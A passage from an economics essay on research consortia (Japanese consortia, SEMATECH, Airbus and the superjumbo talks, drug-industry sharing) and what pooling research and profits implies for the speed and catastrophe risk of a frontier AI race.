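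Sharing the research also removes the hazard externality. On a shared frontier, a developer's extra research still adds only a third of the danger that would come from everyone speeding up, but it also brings the developer's own arrival forward by only a third as much. The developer therefore faces the same trade-off as the industry, and accepts a month of delay whenever that raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by more than about 0.25 percent, for instance from 94 to 94.24 percent. The risk of catastrophe ends up at 6 percent, half the risk when developers pool the whole prize but keep their findings private.

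Developers in Gan's model do less research because each expects to be harmed by its own speed and can no longer win anything by being fast, not because they are free-riding. Free-riding is the cause in Kamien, Muller and Zang's model, where each company hopes the other will pay for the research. In Gan's model, research affects a developer's payoff only through danger and timing, since the computing power saved by doing less of it goes to customers whose payments the model ignores. If the technology were harmless, the developers would have no reason to wait, and publishing everything would leave them all at full speed.

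Gan's developers also gain very little from progress itself, because the total value at stake is the same whenever they arrive, apart from a discount of 0.25 percent a month. A real frontier developer sells each new model as it appears, which gives it a reason to hurry like the one in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. Publication would not remove that reason entirely.

Gan assumes that the shared frontier moves with the average of the developers' research, so three developers that each put half of their computing power into research move no faster together than one would alone. If their findings added up instead, Gan's conclusion would still hold, because each developer would do less research to reach the same slow pace. But the assumption would matter a great deal if they pooled their findings and did not slow down. In Gan's formula, quadrupling the computing power behind research doubles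 the pace of progress at any given level of capability. Three developers whose findings added up completely, and who kept half of their computing power in research, would finish the takeoff period in about 12.5 months instead of 18.

Forming a consortium for capability research is therefore risky, because its effect on speed depends on what the members believe. If they think the technology could destroy them and act on that belief, sharing everything removes the advantage of speed and they slow down. If they think the risk is small, or that an outsider will develop the technology first if they wait, they use each other's discoveries to go faster.

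### How much leaks between frontier developers

The threshold of β = 1/2 makes the actual size of spillovers important. Burr and colleagues find it plausible that β lies between 0 and 0.2 in most industries, though they say this still needs evidence. In that range, joint choice alone would slow research in both economic models.

Knowledge can leak between frontier developers in several ways. Rivals read published papers and study released products, and sometimes they only need to learn that a method works. They can also use distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. This transfers some of the original's abilities without revealing how its developer achieved them, and rivals usually can't do it until the original is on sale. Employees who change jobs can bring unpublished methods with them, including methods behind unreleased models.

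Recent work gives reasons to expect large spillovers in AI but doesn't estimate β for frontier developers. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) notes that researchers widely regard staff moves between companies as critical to the spread of technical knowledge. People acquire AI skills largely by working in highly capable organisations, so the paper hypothesises that companies benefit from one another's AI investments when employees move between them. However, it covers companies in general, most of which use AI but don't build the most capable systems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from tangible ones. AI research produces mostly intangible assets, but frontier developers also depend on chips and data centres, which don't spill over to rivals.

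How quickly findings leak may matter as much as how much leaks. If rivals could copy any finding within six months, no developer could stay much more than six months ahead. In Gan's contest, a six-month lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises a developer's chance of the prize from 33 to 44 percent, and a two-month lead raises it to 37 percent. Fast copying would thus reduce the reward for speed even without a consortium. Axios describes Chinese open-weight models as catching up, which would fit this, but developers can also catch up through their own research.

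Spillovers give a much clearer case for pooling safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that developers do too little of it because they pay all the costs up front while rivals share the benefits. If governments required developers to buy insurance from a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, the developers would in effect have to take part in a joint venture for safety research. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's result supports pooling here, because joint decisions raise the amount of research when most of the benefit reaches rivals.

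Better safety research would also make racing less frightening. Gan calculates that if the same effort yielded a quarter more safety knowledge, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed. But developers would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent. If the yield doubled, they would put 95 percent into capability research, and the risk would be 44 percent, compared with 32 percent at an unchanged speed. On these numbers, pooled safety research would speed up the race but still be worth having, since the developers' response would cancel only about a quarter to a third of the reduction in risk.

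### What Japanese consortia did to research

The best large-scale evidence on pooled research comes from Japan, where the government sponsored consortia among companies for decades. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) compiled a nearly complete list of the projects from 1980 to 1992, with usable data on about 145. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to classes of patents. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project, and compared them with those of research-intensive companies that had not joined. The comparison matters because governments tend to sponsor consortia in growing fields, and strong companies are more likely to join.

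Members and non-members both patented more in the targeted fields after a consortium began, and members' patenting rose further. The simpler comparisons suggest a large gain. The strictest comparison, which accounts for lasting differences between companies and counts only patents also obtained in the United States, shows a gain of about 5 percent. The U.S. requirement filters for quality, since a Japanese company would translate and reformat an application only for its more promising ideas.

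The members' advantage shrank in the sixth to eighth years, as many consortia were ending, and then grew sharply. Until 1990 many of the patents that came directly from joint research had to belong to the consortium and not to the company whose staff had made the discovery. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies sat on useful discoveries until the project was over and then patented them in their own names. (They may also have needed time to build on what they had learned.)

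Consortia worked best when their members had similar technical strengths. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured this similarity by the overlap between members' patent portfolios, on a scale from 0 to 1. A company whose overlap with its partners was 0.2 higher obtained roughly a quarter more American patents in the targeted field, even when compared with its own record in other consortia. Companies that sold competing products seemed to gain less, but this effect was not statistically significant in the strictest test. Consortia that did basic research did better than those that did applied work. Centralised management made no clear difference, and in most tests neither did budget size.

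Frontier developers resemble the successful consortia in that they build very similar systems and could use one another's findings. But they also compete directly and sell the results almost at once, and the Japanese evidence is weakest in that setting. Patents measure how much useful research companies produced, not how quickly they brought a technology to market. The Japanese government also paid part of the cost and chose members with complementary skills.

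Nothing in this record suggests that joint research led companies to put less effort into research. In an earlier study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998), Branstetter and Sakakibara found that companies that joined consortia often spent more on research and got more out of it. In interviews, companies said that when a consortium's technology looked commercially promising, they often ran their own parallel research programme to be ready to sell it once the joint project ended.

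## What did SEMATECH change among American chip makers?

SEMATECH, the best-known American research consortium, began as an imitation of a Japanese one, the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) Project. In the mid-1970s the Japanese government feared that its computer makers would not survive once it opened the market to foreign competitors. Under government pressure, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba began working together on denser chips in 1976 (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998, *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*). The project at first cost about $70 million a year, of which the state paid 40 percent. State funding ended in 1980, and the companies continued the project until 1986, spending about $40 million a year of their own money.

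By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken the Americans in memory chips. It is unclear how much the VLSI Project contributed, but many people in both countries gave it much of the credit. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled that Japanese companies got 98 percent of their wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) through the production line, compared with 80 to 90 percent at American companies. He also recalled that Japanese plants processed two to three times as many wafers in the same time with the same equipment. Moore thought American companies were designing new chips as fast as anyone but were bad at making them.

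In August 1987, 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology). Its members had about 80 percent of the country's chip-making capacity, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996) describes the terms. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Pentagon roughly matched the total, which gave SEMATECH about $200 million a year. Members also sent engineers to its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and it did not limit members' own research. Members therefore shared some costs and knowledge, but not their earnings from selling chips.

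### Why members kept their best processes to themselves

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget in-house, mostly on a factory where the members would develop production methods together. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) reported a tight schedule, under which the factory was to show in 1989 that it could make chips with features 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide and start on 0.5 microns in 1990.

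SEMATECH's members competed on production methods. A company that gets 90 working chips from a wafer while its rivals get 70 can sell each chip for less, and it loses that advantage if it teaches them its methods. Ham and colleagues give members' reluctance to share as the main reason SEMATECH turned away from joint process development in its second year. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, two companies earn most when they plan together and share everything, but the model assumes the companies are identical. SEMATECH's members differed, and those with the best processes had the least to gain from sharing.

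The members also disagreed about SEMATECH's purpose. Moore recalled that some expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. The members learned less from the factory than they had hoped, because they could learn little about mass production without running it at full volume, and SEMATECH's charter did not allow it to make commercial products. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) reported that members spent far more than SEMATECH did on developing processes and would not send it their best engineers. But the members' technical representatives, whose own companies had chosen the visiting engineers, told GAO that the engineers' quality was high or very high.

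In 1989 an internal study found that SEMATECH's members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH then began paying toolmakers to improve their machines. Outside contracts grew from about a fifth of its budget in 1988 to an estimated 48 percent (GAO) to more than 60 percent (Ham and colleagues) in 1991.

Rivals found it much easier to cooperate on tools. A better machine helps every chip maker that buys it, and nobody has to reveal what they do with it. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, equipment and materials became a common platform, and chip makers set themselves apart through their products. The toolmakers, however, also feared that their secrets would leak to one another in a shared laboratory, so SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally let them own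 the resulting inventions.

SEMATECH's members learned something by talking to each other. Several told GAO they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. Fear of competition law had kept them from sharing this information before, but a 1984 law on joint research had since relaxed the rules.

### How much research the members saved

Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH led its members to spend more or less on research. Under what they call the commitment hypothesis, the consortium gets companies to pay for research that each would otherwise leave to others because most of the benefit goes to rivals, so total spending should rise. Under the sharing hypothesis, the 14 members stop duplicating one another's research, so total spending should fall while progress stays the same. Members paid in about $100 million a year, so commitment could have raised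 their spending by at most that amount.

The two hypotheses also differ on whether the government should have paid. Under the commitment hypothesis, companies need a subsidy or some other privilege to stay in the consortium, because they would be tempted to leave high-spillover research to others. Under the sharing hypothesis, Irwin and Klenow think companies would take part without a subsidy because sharing saves them money, as long as minimum dues stop them from free-riding on one another's contributions.

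Irwin and Klenow's data covered 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of the 14 founders. Before 1988, members spent 10.5 percent of their sales on research and non-members 7.4 percent. Afterwards, members spent 11.4 percent and non-members 11.3 percent. Non-members could have almost caught up because new, research-heavy companies had entered the industry, so Irwin and Klenow compared each company with its own past and with other companies in the same year, and adjusted for its age. In their main estimates, membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. Taking 1.4 percent as typical, they calculated that members spent about $300 million a year less than they would have without SEMATECH, a reduction equal to 9 percent of the industry's research spending.

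The $300 million figure counts members' dues as research spending. If they paid $100 million in dues and still spent $300 million less overall, they must have cut their own research by about $400 million, or twice SEMATECH's whole budget. This is plausible if many of them had been running the same experiments.

Irwin and Klenow also asked SEMATECH's members how it had affected their research spending. Only five replied. Three said their research budgets had not changed, and two said SEMATECH had let them spend less.

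In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang tried to reproduce Irwin and Klenow's study and found serious problems. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, and an estimate printed as a fall of 1.04 points should have been a fall of 0.01. In the corrected results for the whole period, research spending fell noticeably only in estimates that gave larger companies more weight. The comparison group was also a poor match, because only 11 of the 71 companies made a broad range of chips, as the members did, and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. After Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five years of data, their estimates ranged from a rise of about 1 percent of sales to a fall of more than 6 percent. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

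They also argue that even a reliable fall in research spending would not show which hypothesis is right. Companies that commit to joint research can end up spending less if little of it leaks, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin showed. Sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two companies each have to complete three preliminary projects before they can develop their own product. If they split the preliminary work, a product that was too expensive may become worth developing, and both then spend more.

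SEMATECH's members probably spent less on research because they duplicated less of it, which implies that they kept up the race at a lower cost. The fall in spending could also mean that they had quietly agreed to compete less hard on research, but this is unlikely. SEMATECH had no say over their private budgets, which paid for most of their research, and new generations of chips started arriving faster in the 1990s.

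Irwin and Klenow found that members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales relative to non-members'. That is several times what members saved on research, so something else must have helped them too. The estimates for investment and productivity were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

Flamm and Wang describe John Horrigan's study of how share prices reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Members that put chips into their own computers, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained a good deal, but members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, gained little. One possible reason is that when every competitor can make chips more cheaply, customers get much of the saving.

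### Did SEMATECH rescue the industry?

American chip makers regained much of their lost market share in the 1990s, and supporters of SEMATECH gave it part of the credit. Moore said many things had contributed to the recovery and that SEMATECH had "certainly played a part". He added that Intel now paid more tax every quarter than the government had ever put into the consortium. That comparison would show the money was well spent only if SEMATECH was the reason for Intel's profits.

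The timing makes it doubtful that SEMATECH caused the industry's recovery. Profits began to recover in 1988, a year before SEMATECH made its first chips. Irwin and Klenow point to other causes from the same years. The dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had reduced Japanese competition, and the market was shifting from memory chips toward microprocessors, where American companies were strong. David Mowery, an economist at Berkeley, told the National Research Council's symposium that better manufacturing may have been necessary for the recovery but was almost certainly not enough. He gave more weight to new products, Japan's long economic slump and the arrival of large chip makers from other countries.

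SEMATECH was also small. Its chief executive, William Spencer, estimated in 1991 that companies, universities and government laboratories were already spending $4 billion to $5 billion a year on the relevant technologies, more than 20 times its budget. GAO expected American equipment to match Japanese equipment by the end of 1992, but also reported that Japanese companies would still make chips more cheaply because a larger share of their chips worked. Some of SEMATECH's money was wasted. It spent heavily to save GCA, a Massachusetts maker of machines that print circuits onto wafers, but too few chip makers bought the machines, and GCA closed its factory in 1993.

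The best evidence that SEMATECH was useful is that its members kept paying for it after federal money ended in 1996. By then the government and the members had each put in about $850 million. The members then paid more than they had when the Pentagon was matching their dues. This shows that they thought SEMATECH was worth the price, but not that it revived the American chip industry.

### The members who left

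LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had given up developing processes for advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies. The three chip makers could buy the improved machines whether or not they were members.

SEMATECH at first limited non-members' access to its results. Toolmakers that developed equipment with its help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license its inventions for the first two years. Non-members and the toolmakers objected so strongly that SEMATECH suspended the sales ban in late 1991 and later dropped the exclusive licences. Members kept the right to buy new equipment first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months.

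A consortium has trouble collecting dues if it shares its results with everyone, and it gives its members an advantage over non-members if it doesn't. GAO's interviews suggest that SEMATECH had not solved either problem. The president of VLSI Research, a market research company, warned that non-members would free-ride if they received the same benefits as members. But the ten non-members that GAO interviewed had generally received slight benefits at most, and most of them said they were too small to pay the $1 million minimum dues.

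Any member could leave SEMATECH after two years' notice, so large members could threaten to go. Tech Monitor reported in 1998 that Motorola, which was paying $20 million a year, had given notice that it would leave unless SEMATECH's research moved closer to its own interests.

After its federal funding ended, SEMATECH could admit foreign companies more easily. In 1995 it set up a project on larger wafers with chip makers from Europe, South Korea and Taiwan, and in 1998 it created International SEMATECH, with foreign companies as members. Semiconductor Digest noted that Japanese companies were not invited. Ten of them already had their own consortium, Selete. SEMATECH moved to Albany, New York, in 2007 and declined until the state university's polytechnic absorbed it in 2015.

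### A common timetable

In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, formed a committee to write a national technology roadmap, and SEMATECH did much of the work. The roadmap set out when each new generation of chips should arrive and which technical problems the industry had to solve first. Toolmakers need this information because they must start work on a machine years before anyone will buy it. Suppliers also need to keep to the same schedule, because nobody can make the new chips until both the printing machines and the materials are ready.

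SEMATECH's 1992 plan called for much shorter gaps between chip generations, and the gaps did shorten. Michael Polcari of IBM told the National Research Council's symposium that the gap had dropped from three years to two. The roadmap probably helped by getting all the necessary tools ready together, but competition between chip makers also pushed them to move sooner. Agreeing on a date could in principle have slowed the industry, since rivals would have less reason to beat it, but no member had promised to wait for the others. A company that met the date was only keeping up, and it had to be early to gain anything. The roadmap therefore worked as a minimum speed, whereas the kind of common rule that Gan models would set a maximum.

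The industry did slow down together once, when it moved from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers. Intel had led the first of the two previous changes in wafer size and IBM the second. Both had paid toolmakers to develop new machines, and people at both companies told Ham and colleagues that the cost had outweighed the benefit of having the machines first. The new tools were likely to cost more than $10 billion to develop, about ten times as much as the last set, so nobody wanted to lead again. The chip makers agreed on standards in advance and moved in what Moore called "lock step".

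In November 1997, seven pilot factories were expected in 1998 and mass production in 2000. By mid-1998, no pilot factories existed and mass production had slipped to 2002. Demand for chips had fallen, and companies had found ways to fit more chips onto the old wafers. Ham and colleagues point out that when an industry follows a single plan and the plan is wrong, every company is wrong at the same time. The chip makers in SEMATECH's project lost little, but toolmakers that had kept to the schedule had spent $25 million or more on each machine and had almost no buyers.

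The chip makers could wait for one another because going first was no longer profitable. Frontier AI developers can't wait in the same way if they expect whoever gets there first to gain much more than the rest.

### Applying the two tests

SEMATECH fails the gap test because its members kept whatever they earned from their chips and pooled none of it. Dues rose with sales, but a member that took $500 million in sales from a rival paid at most $5 million more in dues. Members also shared too little knowledge to remove the advantage of speed. In 1991 they spent 10.6 percent of their sales on research and paid at most about 1 percent to SEMATECH, so they kept control of around nine tenths of their research money.

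SEMATECH also fails the coverage test because it deliberately excluded the strongest rivals, which were Japanese. Its purpose was to help American companies catch up with them. It admitted only American-owned companies at first and in 1988 turned away a Japanese chip maker's American subsidiary. Members' six-to-nine-month head start on new equipment, which they kept even after SEMATECH relaxed its rules, also put other American companies at a disadvantage.

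SEMATECH aimed to speed chip makers up, not slow them down. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80 percent of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. gasworld's *SEMATECH Celebrates 25 Years* still described its work as reducing "the time from innovation to manufacturing". Frontier AI developers that pooled money for better chips, data or testing tools could likewise expect to waste less and perhaps trust one another more, but they would have just as much reason to hurry.

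## What did Airbus do to the contest in airliners?

SEMATECH's members shared tools but kept their own earnings. The European aircraft makers that founded Airbus in 1970 built airliners together, sold them through one sales office and divided the profit. But the group did not include Boeing, by far the strongest maker, and was formed to compete with it.

### A partnership with governments behind it

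In 1970 the American companies Boeing and Douglas held 60 and 26 percent of the world airliner market, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*. Roger Béteille, a founder of Airbus, recalled that no European maker had an aircraft that could compete with theirs worldwide. In 1965 the French, British and German governments began to study a joint wide-body airliner, and two years later they agreed to pay its entire development cost, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*.

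Britain pulled out in April 1969 because it doubted it would soon recover its £60 million. France and Germany went ahead with half each, and the British company Hawker Siddeley made the wings as a private venture. Kingsley-Jones, in *After 30 years, Airbus is ready for its new life*, reports that CASA of Spain took 4.2 percent in 1971 and that Britain returned in 1979 through British Aerospace, which took 20 percent. That left Aérospatiale of France and its German partner (later called Dasa) with 37.9 percent each.

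The partners split the work roughly in proportion to their ownership. The French built the cockpit, the Germans most of the fuselage, the British the wings and the Spanish part of the tail. Airbus itself employed only about 2,200 people, mainly in management, sales and support, while the partners' Airbus subsidiaries employed nearly 30,000. French law allowed the partners to remain independent companies, but each had unlimited liability for the consortium's debts.

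Governments lent the partners money to develop each aircraft, at better than commercial rates. The partners repaid it through a royalty on each aircraft they sold, so the governments bore much of the loss if an aircraft sold badly. American Compass (2023), a think tank that favours industrial policy, puts these launch loans at more than $22 billion by 2018. Loans on these terms encourage racing. In the example of A, B and C, A spends 10 to speed up alone and ends up 5 better off. If a government lent A the 10 and asked for it back only if A won, A would end up 10 better off.

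### Paid as owners and as suppliers

Airbus bought parts from its partners at fixed dollar prices, then divided what remained from aircraft sales among them according to ownership. This discouraged free-riding, because a partner that made its part more cheaply kept the whole saving. But the partners had to agree on the prices, and each gained by overcharging the others. If British Aerospace charged an extra $1 million for wings, it received the whole million as a supplier and lost only $200,000 as the owner of a fifth of Airbus.

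The table applies this to the A320, a short-range airliner, using the ownership and work shares that FlightGlobal published in 1997. The last column assumes that all the partners raise their prices by 10 percent at the same time and that Airbus cannot pass the increase on to airlines.

| Partner | Share of ownership and profit | Share of A320 work | Kept from each extra $1 it alone charges | Effect of a general 10% price rise, per $100 million of work |
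|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aérospatiale | 37.9% | 34% | $0.62 | −$0.3 million |
| Dasa | 37.9% | 34.6% | $0.62 | −$0.3 million |
| British Aerospace | 20% | 24% | $0.80 | +$0.4 million |
| CASA | 4.2% | 5.4% | $0.96 | +$0.1 million |

Partners that did more than their ownership share of the work therefore wanted high prices for parts, and those that did less wanted low ones. Mike Turner, who ran British Aerospace's side of the consortium for seven years, confirmed in Jasper's *Mike Turner of 20% stockholder BAE Systems explains why the AIC move* that a partner's tactics on each project depended on whether its share of the work was above or below its partnership share. After launching the A320, the partners took many years to agree on what each would receive for its parts, because half a percentage point was worth so much money.

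The partners' prices were hard to check. According to a 1998 report by the US International Trade Commission (USITC), the partners did not have to disclose their costs, so only the consortium's financial director knew what an Airbus cost to build. An Airbus official told the commission that partners tended to protect their own positions as shareholders and suppliers at the expense of the best result for Airbus. Overcharging can also lose orders, because if Airbus sets its prices from inflated costs, it will turn down sales that would have made money for the partners as a group.

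Nobody seems to have measured the overcharging. When the partners merged their Airbus businesses, they expected to save €350 million ($308 million) a year, about 2 percent of the consortium's 1999 sales. That figure covers every kind of saving, so the waste from overcharging was probably modest. But Airbus made no operating profit until 1990, so for 20 years the partners could earn money only from the work they did for it. If a consortium of frontier developers bought computing power or staff time from its own members, those members would face the same temptation to overcharge.

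The first attempt to turn Airbus into a single company had collapsed by 1998. The partners disagreed about the value of their factories, and the French feared that a merger between the British and German partners would sideline them. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged to form EADS, which left only two parties to negotiate. They also had a reason to hurry, because Airbus wanted to build a very large airliner for more than $10 billion. Turner doubted that the partners could ever agree on the value of a wing compared with a cockpit on a project of that size. In 2001 EADS and BAE Systems (the former British Aerospace) put their Airbus factories and engineers into one company, owned 80 percent by EADS and 20 percent by BAE Systems. After that, the owners could gain from Airbus only if the whole company did well.

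### What happened to competition

The Airbus partners stopped competing with one another to sell large airliners, though they still competed for the work of building them. British Aerospace at one point fought to stop wing production from moving to Germany. But Europe's makers had not been in a close race before 1970. Each was too weak to challenge the Americans, and pooling combined them into one strong maker.

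Competition with Boeing became much fiercer. Airbus originally aimed for 30 percent of the market and later raised its goal to 50 percent. It took 29 percent of the world's orders in 1996 and 44 percent in 1997. It sometimes cut prices steeply to win orders, and Air India cancelled an order for Boeing 757s after Airbus offered it cheap A320s. Boeing bought its American rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and set out to cut costs. By 2001 Airbus had about half the market, and Turner said it no longer needed to offer special deals to win important airlines. He hoped that Boeing did not want another price war.

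In *Airbus versus Boeing revisited* (2004), Irwin and Pavcnik used prices, sales and aircraft characteristics from 1969 to 1998 to estimate how readily airlines switch between wide-body models. From that, they calculated how far prices exceeded production costs. They found that airlines became more sensitive to price and manufacturers' margins shrank, even though Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas left the market.

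Neven and Seabright (1995), in *European Industrial Policy*, used a model of the industry, with parameters chosen to fit known facts, to estimate how Airbus affected profits and airlines. In *National and European Champions*, Seabright (2005) reports that they expected European governments to earn a comfortable return on their investment, mostly from profits that would otherwise have gone to Boeing. They expected airlines and passengers to gain only modestly, because although competition lowered prices, each maker built fewer aircraft and so had higher costs, and Airbus weakened McDonnell Douglas. Seabright says that events since 1995 seem to have confirmed the estimate, although there are no reliable accounts with which to test it rigorously.

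If this is right, the contest in airliners was largely a fight over profits that one side or the other would have made anyway. Europe's subsidies made sense for Europe, but Seabright concludes that such a subsidy war is "collectively self-defeating" for the world.

### One superjumbo or two?

In January 1993 Boeing and the four Airbus partners began to study whether to build an airliner for 550 to 800 passengers together. This is the closest that rival makers have come to sharing one large prize. John Hayhurst, who ran the project for Boeing, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the market would support "only one airplane" at best. Norris reported that early results of the study suggested sales of up to 500 aircraft by 2010 and perhaps 1,000 by 2020.

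Suppose such an aircraft costs $12 billion to develop, and airlines would pay $20 billion more for the whole fleet than it costs to build. If only one company develops it, that company gains $8 billion. If two companies each develop their own, they split the $20 billion evenly and each loses $2 billion. If they develop one aircraft together, each gains $4 billion. Both do better by sharing than by competing, but each would do best if the other stayed out. Each therefore has a reason to keep working on its own design during the talks.

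Boeing also had the 747, the only very large airliner on sale, which in some years earned as much as a third of its profits. If the joint aircraft destroyed $6 billion of those profits, Boeing's half share would leave it $2 billion worse off than if nobody built a new aircraft. A company that already earns much of the profit in a market has little reason to share the profits from a replacement equally, and it can gain from talks that only delay its rivals.

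Australian Aviation reported that many at the time saw the study as a way to keep Airbus out of the market for very large aircraft. Airbus had only observer status, because Boeing was negotiating with the companies that owned Airbus. The Christian Science Monitor's *The future awaits the `superjumbo'* reported in 1994 that Aérospatiale was suspicious of Boeing's plans for a larger 747, and that the French were urging their partners to speed up a European superjumbo. Nobody has shown that Boeing was stalling. Boeing said it was cautious because a wrong decision could threaten a company's survival, which was true.

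In July 1995 Boeing and the Airbus partners suspended the project for six months to consult airlines. The Airbus partners then met without Boeing and decided it was "futile" to continue, according to the South China Morning Post's *Rivals drop plans for mega-aircraft*. The two sides had also been struggling to settle who would build the aircraft and how to set up a joint company without breaking antitrust law.

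After the talks ended, the companies argued in public over what the study meant. Boeing used it to claim that a new superjumbo would cost $12 billion to $15 billion and sell only 500 aircraft in 20 years, which gave airlines a good reason to buy its larger, improved 747s instead. FlightGlobal reports that airlines waited to see what Airbus would offer and played the two makers against each other, and that Boeing dropped the larger 747 when it could not get firm orders.

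Airbus launched its superjumbo, the A380, in December 2000. A working-paper version of Irwin and Pavcnik's study predicted that the A380 could reduce the 747's share of long-range wide-body sales by up to 14.8 percentage points, but would reduce the share of Airbus's own large aircraft even more. Airbus ended production in 2021 after delivering 251. Boeing launched a stretched 747 in 2005 and sold about 150. The two companies had each built a very large aircraft for a market that Hayhurst estimated had room for only one, and even that estimate proved too high.

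### Trying to limit the race by treaty

Governments can decide such a contest with subsidies. In the superjumbo example, suppose European governments pay $3 billion of the development cost. Airbus then gains $1 billion even if Boeing builds a rival aircraft, so it will build whatever Boeing does, and Boeing is better off staying out. With Boeing out, Airbus gains $11 billion, at a cost of $3 billion in public money. But if the United States gives Boeing the same subsidy, both companies build. Each company gains $1 billion but its government pays $3 billion, so each side ends up $2 billion worse off.

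In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit government support for airliner makers. They banned production subsidies, capped direct support at 33 percent of the cost of developing a new aircraft, and limited how much makers could benefit from government research. Airbus also had to repay loans aircraft by aircraft instead of putting off repayment, which made it more expensive to win orders with very low prices.

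Irwin and Pavcnik compared aircraft prices before and after the agreement, using data from 1985 onwards. After adjusting for economic growth, oil prices, market concentration and the general trend, they found that prices were about 3.7 percent higher after the agreement. They would expect a rise of that size if the agreement had raised makers' cost per aircraft by about 5 percent. Airbus and Boeing raised their prices by similar amounts, possibly because Airbus's increase let Boeing charge more too. They had no market without a treaty for comparison, so something else that happened around 1992 could also explain the rise.

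The two sides disagreed about the rules almost at once. According to GAO's *International Trade* (1994), the Europeans estimated in March 1993 that American research support might have exceeded the limit. In July the United States, using its own method, reported no benefit. The Europeans had not disclosed the terms of their older loans, so the Americans could not tell whether anyone had made them more generous. The agreement had no formal way to settle disputes. Both sides also tried to bring in Japan, Russia, China and others that might one day build large airliners, but GAO found that these countries did not think joining was in their interest.

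In 2004 the United States withdrew from the agreement and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about European launch loans. Europe filed its own complaint about American support for Boeing. The WTO found that both sides had given illegal subsidies. It allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019 and Europe to put them on about $4 billion of American goods in 2020.

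In June 2021 the two sides suspended those tariffs for five years. They agreed to finance their aircraft makers only on market terms and to act together against unfair support elsewhere, mainly in China. By then China was testing its own competitor to the A320, so the two sides had begun to worry about a new entrant.

The truce is now under strain because a limit on subsidies is hard to keep when neither side can see what the other is paying. In June 2026 the European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, announced a record €3 billion loan to Airbus for research and development. The EU extended its suspension of tariffs that summer (Corry, 2026, *EU extends tariff waiver on US aircraft and parts*). But in October the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that he had received "no details about this loan" (Naharnet, 2026, *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade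 deal at risk*). The EU replied that it remained fully committed to the 2021 deal.

### Sharing the gains against Boeing

Airbus passes the gap test among its own members. They shared the profit from every aircraft, so none could gain by getting to market before the others, though they still competed on a smaller scale over prices and work because they were also suppliers. Airbus fails the coverage test because Boeing was outside. Pooling added a serious contender to the race, whereas it would remove one if A, B and C were three leading developers. Pooling could also add a contender in AI if governments or companies that are too far behind to win alone combine their money to build a joint frontier developer.

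The superjumbo study could have passed both tests, at least for that one aircraft, because it included the only companies seriously planning to build one. Its failure suggests that coverage is hardest to get when one rival already holds most of the market. Boeing would have needed more than half of the joint aircraft to make up for lost 747 sales, and the Europeans, whose governments were willing to lend to them, had little reason to accept less than half.

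## What have drug companies been willing to share?

A drug company that patents a successful medicine has the sole right to sell it for years, and a rival that reaches the same molecule a few months later may get nothing. Yet since the 1990s the biggest companies have repeatedly paid for research together, and some of these consortia have given away all their results. The companies have been far less willing to share the earnings from finished drugs.

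### Giving away genetic markers

A single nucleotide polymorphism (SNP) is a place in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA. If people with a disease tend to have a particular letter there, a gene that contributes to the disease may lie nearby. In the late 1990s drug companies expected to need large numbers of these markers, and smaller companies were racing to patent them. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) describes how Abbott Laboratories announced in 1997 that it would invest up to $45 million in Genset, a Paris biotechnology company, to build two private SNP databases and patent the promising markers. In 1999 The Independent reported that Genset was said to be asking between £30 million and £60 million for its rights to two genetic traits linked to prostate cancer.

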